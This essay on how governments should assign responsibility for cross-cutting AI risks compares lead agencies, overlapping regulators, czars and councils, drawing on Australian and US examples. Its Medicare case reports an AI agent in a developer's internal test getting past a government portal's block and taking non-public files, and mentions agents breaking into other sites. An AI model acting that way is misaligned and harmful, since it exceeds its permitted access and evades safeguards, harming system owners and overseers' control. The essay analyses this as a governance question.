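# Lead agency or cross-government coordination: who should be responsible for AI risks that cut across government

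## What it means for a government to own a risk

Governments divide their work by subject. A health department looks after hospitals, an aviation regulator certifies aircraft, a police force investigates crimes, and each has its own laws and budget and a minister or director who speaks for it. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits this arrangement badly, because the same AI model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and sort job applications. When the model causes harm, or seems likely to, several departments may have reason to step in, and it can be hard to tell which of them has to.

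A cross-cutting risk is one whose causes, effects or remedies fall within the remits of several government bodies. Floods and epidemics are examples, and governments have long experience of dividing responsibility for them. An orphaned risk is one that no government body has both the duty and the power to deal with as a whole, though many bodies may be working on parts of it.

Australia came close to this position in late 2025. *Keep Australians safe*, a part of the national AI plan by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, left agencies and regulators responsible for AI harms within their own fields. The medicines regulator oversaw AI in medical-device software, the Treasury had reviewed consumer law, the Attorney-General was rewriting privacy law, and the Department of Home Affairs led on national security policy for AI. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise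 everyone else. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School made a respectable case for spreading responsibility this way in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, arguing that the uses of AI are so diverse that it makes sense to build on existing law and look for gaps in it.

Risks that start in the model itself lack a clear owner. The AI Legislation Stress Test drew on 64 experts in AI and public policy. In an August 2025 press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (EIN Presswire), its lead author, Greg Sadler, accepted that the medicines regulator should handle medical devices and the aviation regulator aircraft. But he said the experts had found that "no one is in charge" of the dangers of general-purpose models. The press release is not a neutral source, since it comes from the team behind the report, and it came out some months before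 the plan. However, the plan did not put anyone in charge of these dangers either. It gave the new institute an advisory role and asked existing regulators to tell the institute about any gaps they found in the law.

### Five parts of ownership

A risk owner is the body or official that must know of a risk, act on it and answer for failure. In practice governments apply the word "responsible" to anything from a line in a strategy document to a staffed office that can shut down a factory, so it helps to break ownership up. The following is a working definition, put together for comparing institutions and not taken from any statute. A body owns a risk to the extent that it has:

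1. A mandate that names the risk. A general duty to look after health or security leaves room for honest officials to assume that somebody else has the matter in hand.
2. A right to information. The body can require companies and other departments to tell it what it needs to know, and does not depend on their goodwill.
3. Authority to act. It can give orders, impose penalties, halt an activity, or direct other bodies that can.
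4. Money and staff. For advanced AI this includes people who understand the models well enough to question the companies that build them.
5. Someone who must answer for failure, meaning an identifiable person whom a parliament, a court or a superior can call to account.

A body or official can easily have some of these parts without the others. A testing institute may have excellent staff but no authority, and a minister may have to answer to parliament for events that no official had the power to prevent. Few risks of any kind would pass all five tests in full, so the definition works better as a scale than as a pass mark. A risk is orphaned when no single body holds both the first part, the duty, and the third, the power. A risk that is not orphaned can still be poorly owned, for example by a body that has a clear duty and real powers but learns of trouble months late.

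### Some basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the label passes to new models as the technology improves. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 describes two routes to it. On the passive route, people stop supervising the system properly, perhaps because it is too fast or opaque to follow or because they trust it too much. On the active route, the system works against its overseers.

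Making rules, testing models and responding to emergencies are different jobs. Rule-makers need legal powers and inspectors, testers need scientists and access to the models, and emergency responders need to be reachable at night and able to call on other services. At the time of that briefing, the UK had an AI Security Institute to test models and a Central AI Risk Function, inside the science and technology department, to coordinate work on reducing AI risks. It had no AI-specific law, and AI came under the existing law for the setting in which it was used.

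Governments can also concentrate these jobs or spread them. In the most concentrated arrangement, a single body is responsible for the whole risk. In a looser one, an existing body leads while others keep their own duties, as with the lead government department in the UK. In a still looser one, a standing council of officials coordinates agencies that remain independent. In the loosest, agencies only keep each other informed. Theorists of public administration have long disagreed on whether overlap between agencies is wasteful or a useful safeguard in case one fails.

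Three cases test these arrangements. In case A, an AI agent enters a public system without permission. In case B, a general-purpose model gives someone real help towards a biological weapon. In case C, a hiring system unlawfully screens out job applicants. Case A has happened, and enough detail is public to ask who held each part of ownership.

### Case A: the Medicare portal

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran an internal evaluation in which an agent had to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then went to a statistics portal operated by Services Australia, the agency that runs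 Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the block and retrieved non-public files along with public ones. According to *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* in Information Age, OpenAI described the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

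Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed chronology, drawing on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, which was still 18 June in the United States, the date other accounts use. Nobody noticed at the time. After other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, the company reviewed the records of its earlier runs and found the Australian breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August; OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August.

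At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia mailbox where members of the public can report security weaknesses. The agency's cyber-security staff found the email the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. They began checking the claim on 14 September and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. According to TechRadar, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber-security service, that same day. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

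Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public on 24 September, at a press conference in New York (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and opened with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's e-mail (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

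The damage was slight, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The incident was also not a full case of loss of control. The agent acted outside its instructions and nobody was watching closely enough to notice, which resembles the passive route, but there is no sign that anybody tried and failed to stop it. The case is useful because so many public bodies were connected to it.

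Several government bodies had mandates relevant to the incident. Services Australia had to protect its portal against any intruder, human or AI. Home Affairs led on AI security policy, and the AI Safety Institute was to monitor what models could do. By the time OpenAI's e-mail came, there was also an Office of AI, whose task was to oversee the design of national AI standards. The government had announced it in July, within the Prime Minister's department, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Chaney welcomes national approach on AI but says Government is still lagging* (2026). The government's descriptions of these remits did not mention the risk that a developer's agents might stray into public systems during a test. For emergencies, the national plan had promised only that the government would consider how its crisis management framework should deal with AI harms.

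The weakest part was the right to information, which nobody had. When the hearing took place, Australia was still considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI's notice was voluntary. Kwon explained in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* that OpenAI staff had seen a technical situation and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. That made some sense, because Services Australia was the body that could repair the portal. But the agency's staff had no fast way to reach the people who needed to ask what else OpenAI's agents had been doing.

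About 92 days passed between the access and the Prime Minister's office hearing of it. For roughly 54 of those days, OpenAI had not noticed or had not recorded the episode. For another 29, it knew but had not told Australia, and for the last nine, the Australian government knew but the Prime Minister's office did not. A clearer chain of command in Canberra could therefore have shortened the delay by nine days at most, unless it had also brought better detection. No reorganisation could have shortened the rest of the delay without a duty on companies to report.

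Authority was split in a similar way. Services Australia could fix its own system and began to do so, with forensic help from the Signals Directorate. Neither agency appeared to have any authority over how OpenAI trains and tests its agents. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Rebecca Johnson, an expert in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, as saying, "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models." The police did have powers, since Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but the Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. It is also unsettled whether OpenAI committed an offence, since no one at the company appears to have intended the agent to break in.

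Money and staff were unevenly distributed. Services Australia had a cyber-security operations centre that worked around the clock, but the relevant mailbox was checked only once a day. According to IDM, the AI Safety Institute had A$30 million and an advisory role without statutory powers. ADM+S Centre's *Red warning light* puts the allocation to the UK's equivalent at around A$460 million in the 2025 spending review and Canada's at around A$50 million over five years. These sums cover different periods and functions, so the comparison is rough. Even with more money, the institute would still have had to wait for OpenAI's e-mail.

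Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for government services, was answerable for failures of the portal. She asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform, and later tabled the correspondence after a senator requested it. Nobody had equivalent responsibility for the wider risk. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese blamed the company for the late notice and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. The apology at the October hearing came from an OpenAI executive.

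The risk to the portal therefore had an owner, though a slow one, but in June 2026 the broader risk that a company's agents would break into public systems had no owner. The government's remedy is consistent with this. On 10 November it accepted the 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that fail to report cyber incidents rapidly or that refuse independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the safety assessments. These measures would supply a right to information and authority over developers, the two parts of ownership most clearly missing, but they need legislation, which the government expected to put to parliament in 2027. A parliamentary committee then made 46 further recommendations, which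 do not change the law either, as the law firm Piper Alderman noted in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

### Cases B and C: a weapon and a job application

In case B, "real help" means help that the person could not easily have found elsewhere. In August 2025, OpenAI said its GPT-5 model might meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and Google gave a similar warning about one of its models. Both companies were describing what a model might do, not reporting an attack. The experts in the AI Legislation Stress Test made access to dangerous capabilities, which covers cyber attacks as well as bioweapons, their top policy priority. They rated the consequences "severe", which on their scale meant 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in economic harm, and 42% of them chose a higher rating. These ratings are judgements and are not based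 on a series of past events.

Intelligence services, police, public health authorities and whoever oversees laboratories and their suppliers share responsibility for case B, while a private company, often in another country, controls the model's safeguards. In Australia, Home Affairs coordinates a multiagency group on synthetic biology and AI, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The group brings together the right officials, but the plan mentions no power for it to demand a company's test results or hold back a release. A parliamentary committee asked in October 2026 for monitoring of the bioweapon risk, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which retells an ABC News report. In the Medicare incident, Services Australia could fix its portal after a late warning, but a government that learns of case B three months afterwards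 may already be counting casualties. An owner would therefore need its information and authority before the model goes on sale.

Case C is slower and much more ordinary. Suppose an employer uses software to rank applicants, and the software unlawfully marks down people with disabilities. Employment, discrimination and privacy law may all apply to a single rejection, so the risk cuts across government. But some body presumably has a duty to enforce the law already, so the risk does not obviously lack an owner. IDM's *AI in the Workplace* reported that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended going further in February 2025. The committee wanted to class AI used in employment decisions as high-risk, ban final decisions without human oversight and ensure that employers stay liable for what their systems decide. The Business Council of Australia objected to "duplicative regulations",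 which is a fair worry where several laws already cover the same conduct.

That December's national plan dropped the mandatory guardrails the government had proposed for high-risk AI. By August 2026, AI safety at work had become a priority area for an Artificial Intelligence Workplace and Employment Forum, according to *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* by the law firm Gadens, which advised employers to watch for any recommendations. Lack of information may be a bigger problem here than lack of mandate or authority. Rejected applicants rarely learn that software made the decision, and employers may know little about how the vendor's product ranks people, so even a regulator with all the legal powers it needs can wait a long time for the first complaint.

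## One agency or several: what theory says about overlap

Critics of the Australian arrangement complained that nobody was in charge, and the obvious remedy is to put one body in charge. For more than half a century, scholars of public administration have debated whether this is a good idea, mostly without AI in mind. They disagree about overlap, where two or more agencies have authority over the same problem.

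Overlap between agencies is normal, at least in the United States, where the average law gives authority to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Making one agency solely responsible for each AI risk would be fairly unusual.

### The argument for a single owner

The oldest argument for putting a single agency in charge of a risk is that it makes clear who is to blame if things go wrong. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* cites the political scientist Herman Finer, who argued in 1941 that democratic government depends on clear lines of command. The argument assumes that officials take more care over a risk when they expect to answer for it, and that officials who share a risk can blame each other. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) adds that when agencies share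 responsibility, members of Congress can take credit for popular decisions and blame unpopular ones on agencies they do not oversee. It also cites the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that when Congress gives two agencies the same job, the most common result is that one leaves it to the other.

A single owner can also pool expertise. Specialists in frontier models are scarce, and if five agencies hire two each, perhaps none can run a serious test, whereas one agency with ten might. This is a good argument for pooling machine learning expertise, but case B, the biological weapon, also requires microbiologists, and case C, the hiring system, requires discrimination lawyers. These people already work elsewhere in government, and a central AI agency would move the AI specialists further away from them.

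The remaining argument for a single agency is that it can act as soon as it knows enough, without consulting others. However, it would have taken just as long to find out about the Medicare breach.

American food safety shows what worries supporters of consolidation. Fifteen federal agencies played a part in it when Freeman and Rossi wrote. The Food and Drug Administration regulated most foods, while the Department of Agriculture handled meat, poultry and processed egg products. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination and inefficient use of resources. In financial regulation, critics complained that the five federal agencies duplicated each other's work and that some firms still escaped regulation altogether.

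The firms that escaped are an example of underlap, a term from the legal scholar Jacob Gersen's article on "overlapping and underlapping jurisdiction" in the 2006 *Supreme Court Review*. Underlap means that part of a problem lies outside every agency's remit, and an orphaned risk is closely related to it. The financial example suggests that a government can have overlap and underlap at the same time.

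### The argument for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in 1969, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened with a flight that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because other features of the aircraft could compensate. Landau thought that duplication in government could be valuable for similar reasons. If an organisation had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", he wrote, nobody could detect its errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

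Freeman and Rossi give an example from offshore drilling. If the drilling regulator failed to enforce its safety standards, a Coast Guard inspection of the rig might still find the fault. They also cite Gersen for the view that overlap can set up useful competition between agencies. The heart of the case, though, is insurance against one agency's failure, and the insurance argument has five premises:

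1. Any agency will miss some hazards.
2. Agencies tend to miss different hazards.
3. One agency's discovery is enough to bring about action.
4. Each agency works as hard as it would alone.
5. The extra protection is worth the extra cost to taxpayers and companies.

Few people would dispute that every agency misses things. Any of the other premises can be false, and simple arithmetic shows how much depends on them.

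### Counting missed hazards

As an invented example, suppose one agency misses 20% of hazards, and the government sets up a second, equally good agency to look for the same hazards.

| Arrangement | Each agency misses | The government fails to act |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 20% | 20% |
| Two independent agencies | 20% | 4% |
| Two agencies with a shared blind spot | 20% | about 11% |
| Two agencies that relax because the other exists | 50% | 25% |
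| Two independent agencies that must both agree to act | 20% | 36% |

If two agencies each miss a hazard 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Adding the second agency greatly reduces the chance of a miss, which explains why engineers like backup systems.

Now suppose that 10% of hazards are undetectable to both agencies. Each agency still misses 20% overall, so it must miss one in nine of the remaining hazards (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2). The chance that both miss a hazard is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 11%. Adding a third agency with the same blind spot would lower this only to about 10%. If three agencies each missed 20% of hazards fully independently, the chance that all three miss a hazard would be 0.8%.

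Agencies that oversee AI are likely to share blind spots, because they may depend on the same few developers for information. Adding a dozen Australian agencies would not have revealed the Medicare breach any sooner if they had all relied on OpenAI's e-mail to learn of it. Agencies can also share a blind spot if they focus on the same stage of a system's life. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a mapping project which found that regulators focus disproportionately on late stages, such as deployment and monitoring. The paper still favours spreading authority over AI among many centres. But if all of those centres examine only finished products, they will all miss an agent that misbehaves during a developer's internal test.

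A second agency is therefore most useful when it has its own source of information. For case A, the intrusion into a public system, that source might be the access logs of government servers. For case B, it might be tests that government scientists run themselves, and for case C, employer audits that can start without a complaint.

The last row of the table assumes that both agencies must agree before the government acts. The hazard then gets through whenever either agency misses it, which happens 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of the time, nearly twice the failure rate of a single agency. *The More the Merrier* (Biber, 2012) makes a related point about lobbying. An interest group that wants to prevent action has to win over both agencies if either can act alone, but only one if that agency holds a veto. So a law that lets either agency halt the release of a model is very different from a law that requires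 both to agree, although the organisation chart may look the same.

Letting either agency halt a model alone produces more false alarms. If each agency wrongly halts 5% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, at least one will wrongly halt almost 10%. Duplication also has more ordinary drawbacks. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied public-private partnerships in China and linked redundancy in the bureaucracy to contractors' costs of complying with regulations. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on the hazard. A government might reasonably tolerate many false alarms in case B but few in case C.

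### When agencies relax

The 25% in the table comes from a different problem, which economists call free riding: each agency does less because it expects the other to do the work. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, pointed out that earlier research could not deal with such problems because it took agencies' behaviour as given. In his game-theoretic model, a political superior chooses how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies can have their own policy preferences, even ones opposed to the superior's, and can choose their policy or how much effort to make. Freeman and Rossi report that Ting found redundancy can still help a superior whose agencies' preferences differ from hers.

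A much simpler model than Ting's can show when free riding does damage. Suppose that hard work cuts an agency's miss rate from 50% to 20%, and that the agency cares only whether somebody catches the hazard. If it is the only agency, working hard catches 30 more hazards in every 100. If a second agency catches half of all hazards without working hard, the first agency's effort adds only 15 catches, and if the second agency is working hard, it adds only 6.

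Suppose next that the agency will work hard only if doing so catches at least 20 more hazards. It will work hard if it is alone, but relax if another agency covers the same hazards. The other agency will reason the same way, so together they will miss 25% of hazards, while a single agency would have missed 20%. If catching 10 more hazards is enough to justify the effort, one agency will work hard while the other relaxes, and together they will miss 10%. Free riding makes overlap less useful in both cases, but it makes two agencies worse than one only in the first.

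Each agency has a reason to relax because it cares only about the joint result. If ministers hold each agency to account for the hazards it missed, even when the other agency caught them, each has much less reason to relax. For AI, this would require a record of what each body knew and when, like the chronology the Australian government tabled after the Medicare breach. Supporters of overlap can therefore also use the argument about blame, since two agencies can each have a clear duty and answer for it separately.

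Scott Sagan applied similar worries to nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards on nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists the three mechanisms Sagan had in mind: guards leave the work to one another (social shirking), people who feel well protected take bigger risks (overcompensation), and a single fault brings down the whole system (common-mode error). An extra engine on an aircraft, for example, makes it less likely that every engine will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, adding guards makes it more likely that one of them is an insider working for the attackers.

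The insider problem matters for case B because each additional agency that holds a developer's most dangerous test results is another place where somebody could leak or steal them.

It is hard to say how strong these effects are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that Sagan's shirking figures depend heavily on how much each extra guard is assumed to reduce the others' effectiveness. In Sagan's example, one guard working alone is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so six guards together are useless. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by a twentieth of its current level, total protection climbs to almost 100%. Bunn knew of no public data showing which assumption was closer to the truth. He added that having more guards can improve morale, since guards who expect to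 lose may run away. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of Sagan's three claims, and the insider problem caused most of the harm in it. But the simulation started from Sagan's own hypotheses, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effects are in practice.

Bunn suggested collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. Governments could do something similar with AI, for instance by giving two agencies a model with a known dangerous capability and seeing whether each finds it. Without such exercises, nobody can say whether a second AI agency would bring the failure rate closer to 4% or to 25%.

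### Different kinds of shared authority

Freeman and Rossi avoid the word "redundancy" because it suggests that agencies literally repeat each other's work. They prefer to speak of shared regulatory space, and they distinguish four ways of sharing it:

- Agencies do essentially the same job, as the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission do in enforcing competition law.
- Agencies do similar jobs for different products or sectors, as in food safety.
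- Agencies with different missions have to cooperate on certain tasks. Along the American border, for example, police work alongside the managers of parks and forests.
- Several agencies must all approve an activity, such as the building of a power line across federal land.

Case C is closest to the competition-law example, because several laws can apply to the same rejected applicant, and a government could probably merge some of the enforcement without losing much. Case B looks more like the border example. Intelligence services and public health authorities have different missions and neither could do the other's work, so merging them would help little. In case A, the most important problem was an underlap, and neither merging nor coordinating the existing agencies would have given any of them authority over OpenAI's tests.

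Freeman and Rossi accept that merging agencies sometimes makes sense, but they consider it rarely feasible in American politics. Congressional committees are reluctant to give up oversight, agencies guard their autonomy and budgets, and the groups that benefit from an agency defend it. They prefer better coordination in most cases.

Coordination is separate from overlap, though people often confuse the two. In *Functional Government in 3-D*, Camacho and Glicksman describe authority along three dimensions, as centralised or decentralised, overlapping or distinct, and coordinated or independent. Agencies may coordinate closely or not at all, whether or not their remits overlap. In *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (2019), they use the American restructuring of bank regulation to examine the harm caused by confusing the two.

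The same confusion arises easily with AI. Someone who calls AI oversight "fragmented" may mean that agencies duplicate work, that they fail to share information, or that nobody covers general-purpose models. Regular meetings of agency heads might solve the information-sharing problem but do little about the gap in coverage. They could even make blind spots worse if the agencies came to rely on one shared assessment and stopped making their own.

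### Lessons from international bodies

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of trade, environmental and other international agreements to judge whether AI needed a central global body. They did not assess the choice between agencies within one government, so the right-hand column below is an extrapolation from their findings.

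| Consideration | What Cihon and colleagues concluded | Does it carry over to one government? |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Favours a central body | Largely, if ministers back the body |
| Efficiency and participation | Favours a central body | Yes |
| Slowness and brittleness | Counts against a central body | Brittleness does; slowness only partly |
| Wide membership or strict rules | Counts against a central body | Mostly not |
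| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | Only where companies can choose their regulator |
| Policy coordination | Depends on the design | Yes, and it should be easier |

The points about efficiency apply most directly to national government. Separate international bodies must each hire scarce machine-learning experts, and small states and campaign groups struggle to attend all the meetings. Government departments compete for experts in the same way, and a charity that wants to comment on AI policy would rather deal with one office than several.

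International negotiations can be slow. Trade negotiators took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts among 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months to reach a deal among 125 parties in the round that began in 1986. A single government does not have to wait for other countries to agree, although it may have to wait for its own parliament, as Australia must for its promised regulator. A strict treaty may also drive powerful states away, but a company cannot opt out of a national law. At most, it can withhold its products or move its work abroad.

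Cihon and colleagues also worried that a central body would be brittle, because lobbyists would have a single target and the body might not adapt when the technology changed. In their view, a decentralised system would collapse only if all its institutions failed at the same time. This is Landau's argument again, and it has the same weakness, because institutions that share a blind spot can fail together.

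Policies can conflict when they aren't coordinated. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, although these gases also warm the climate. The treaty had to be amended to resolve the conflict. Within one country, a prime minister or president can at least order two departments to stop working against each other, though independent regulators may not have to obey.

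Cihon and colleagues left open whether one body or several would be better. They thought a well-designed central body could be beneficial but a badly designed one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and they recommended watching whether the existing bodies conflicted, cooperated and filled gaps. The paper is better used as a checklist than as a final answer, because it relies on historical comparisons and appeared in 2020, before governments had set up AI safety institutes.

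### Dividing the work by function

A government can divide the work on a risk among several bodies. One can test AI models, another can make and enforce the rules, and a third can respond to emergencies. American workplace safety works somewhat like this. As Freeman and Rossi explain, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets standards and inspects workplaces, while a separate commission hears the cases against employers. Congress often separates functions this way to keep judgements impartial, and Freeman and Rossi, who generally favour coordination, make an exception for this arrangement.

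There are similar reasons to divide the work on AI. A tester that also writes the rules may be slow to report that the rules have failed. An agency with all three jobs may also neglect whichever is hardest to measure, a danger economists analyse with the multitask model.

Dividing the work also lets a government choose how much overlap to have in each part. In *The Functions of Overlapping Pollution Control Federalism* (2019), Camacho and Glicksman argue that debates about overlap in pollution control have neglected this question. For AI, overlap seems most valuable in testing, where a second team may find what the first missed. Two sets of rules are harder to justify, since companies must comply with both. In an emergency, overlap can be dangerous because two teams may give contradictory orders.

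But agencies that divide a job depend on each other, whereas overlapping agencies can back each other up. If a tester, a rule-maker and an emergency responder each do their part 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three succeed only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Much can go wrong at the handovers, as it did with OpenAI's warning to Services Australia. In case B, a tester who discovers that a model gives real help with a biological weapon needs to already know which official can stop the model's release and how to reach that person the same night.

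## Lead officials and coordinating councils

A tester can call the right official at night only if the government has already chosen one. Governments often try to do this without setting up a new regulator, either by naming someone to lead or by bringing senior people together to coordinate the rest. Press reports use "czar", "task force" and "council" loosely, but these arrangements differ a good deal in how much responsibility anyone has for a risk.

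### Four arrangements

A lead agency is an existing body that a government names as mainly responsible for a risk that others also handle. In England, for example, the environment department leads on flooding, although fire services and local councils do much of the practical work. A lead agency already has staff, a budget and a minister, and it keeps its legal powers. Being named lead does not usually let it give orders to other departments.

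A czar is someone a president or prime minister asks to coordinate the work of several agencies. In the United States, "AI czar" is an informal title (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026). Most of a czar's influence comes from access to the leader.

An advisory task force is a group of officials, sometimes joined by outsiders, who study a problem for a limited time and recommend what to do. A council with statutory powers is a group of agency heads whom the legislature has authorized to make certain decisions, usually by vote.

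The table shows which parts of ownership each arrangement typically has. Individual bodies vary.

| | Mandate | Right to information | Authority to act | Money and staff | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | Yes | As far as its existing laws allow | In its own field | Its own, shared with other duties | Its minister or head |
| Czar | Yes, while the leader wants it | Rarely; relies on the leader's backing | None directly | A small office or none | The czar, to the leader |
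| Advisory task force | Yes, for a limited time | Rarely | None of its own | Mostly borrowed | The chair, to whoever set it up |
| Council with statutory powers | Yes, in law | Often | The decisions listed in the law | Often its own | The members jointly |

### The Super Intelligence Force

In autumn 2026 the United States combined a czar with an advisory task force. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, it directed the formation of a Super Intelligence Force. The order also made "super intelligence" the administration's term for AI in general, though researchers normally use the term only for systems far more capable than people. On 4 October Trump confirmed that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead the Force and serve as AI czar.

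Clayton has three vice-chairs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Emil Michael runs technology at the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor heads the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* also lists Wiles as a member, so she belongs to a group that reports to her. The Vice President and the Defense Secretary are members too. David Sacks, the previous AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, take part from outside government.

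Most of what the public knows about the charter comes from a Wall Street Journal report that other outlets retold. Under the charter, industry remains the main manager of AI risk. The Force reviews the risks and how companies report hacks and breaches to the government, then recommends how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", the powers agencies already have by law. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report such incidents. The Force's report to the president is also to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation.

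The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, starting a 120-day clock, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027, although the administration may extend the Force or move its functions to an agency. The members also agreed to commission a risk study from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

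The Force divided its work among three committees, led by Michael on reporting and response, Kupor on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson on law enforcement and responsibility. This is a clearer division than Australia had during the Medicare breach, since a developer with something to report can at least see who should receive it. But Clayton said any enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* summarised a White House account of the meeting that recorded no discussion of new laws or rules. The Force therefore cannot fine a developer or stop a test, though some members can act through their own agencies where existing law applies.

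At the Force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how banks, energy firms and other critical businesses could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

Accounts differ on who would get this protection. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack overwhelms. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic retelling of a Bloomberg report, instead presents the relief as a way to get AI companies to report incidents. It adds that the task force asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months, possibly longer. The difference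 matters because relief for a hacked bank removes a reason to keep quiet about the attack, while relief for the developer whose agent did the hacking also removes some of its reason to prevent the next one.

### Coordination inside the Justice Department

The Justice Department also needed to coordinate internally, because the FBI, several divisions and the United States Attorneys' Offices can all take up an AI case. On 13 October Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, which the department announced on 5 November. It absorbed the AI task force that his predecessor, Pam Bondi, had announced in January, including its staff and open matters. Blanche or two officials he has chosen will chair the new task force.

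The National Law Review (2026) lists six functions in the founding memorandum:

1. Organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI.
2. Deconflict investigations and cases.
3. Recommend enforcement priorities.
4. Serve as the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force and other agencies.
5. Take over the earlier task force's work and coordinate civil suits that the department brings.
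6. Write guidance on prosecutions and company compliance, and advise on new laws and rules.

Deconflicting cases means finding out when two offices are pursuing the same target and agreeing how they will proceed before they interfere with each other. Somebody has to know about both cases, so the memorandum includes a notice rule. If the task force asks, prosecutors should tell it when they open an AI investigation and again before they file charges or settle. They can skip the notice in urgent situations, such as when public safety is under imminent threat or evidence might be lost.

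Prosecutors do not appear to need the task force's approval for their cases, but The National Law Review predicts that even the notice rule will slow investigations somewhat and give defence lawyers another place to argue their case. The memorandum calls for a process that does not cause delay, but the task force still has to design it.

### A council that can vote

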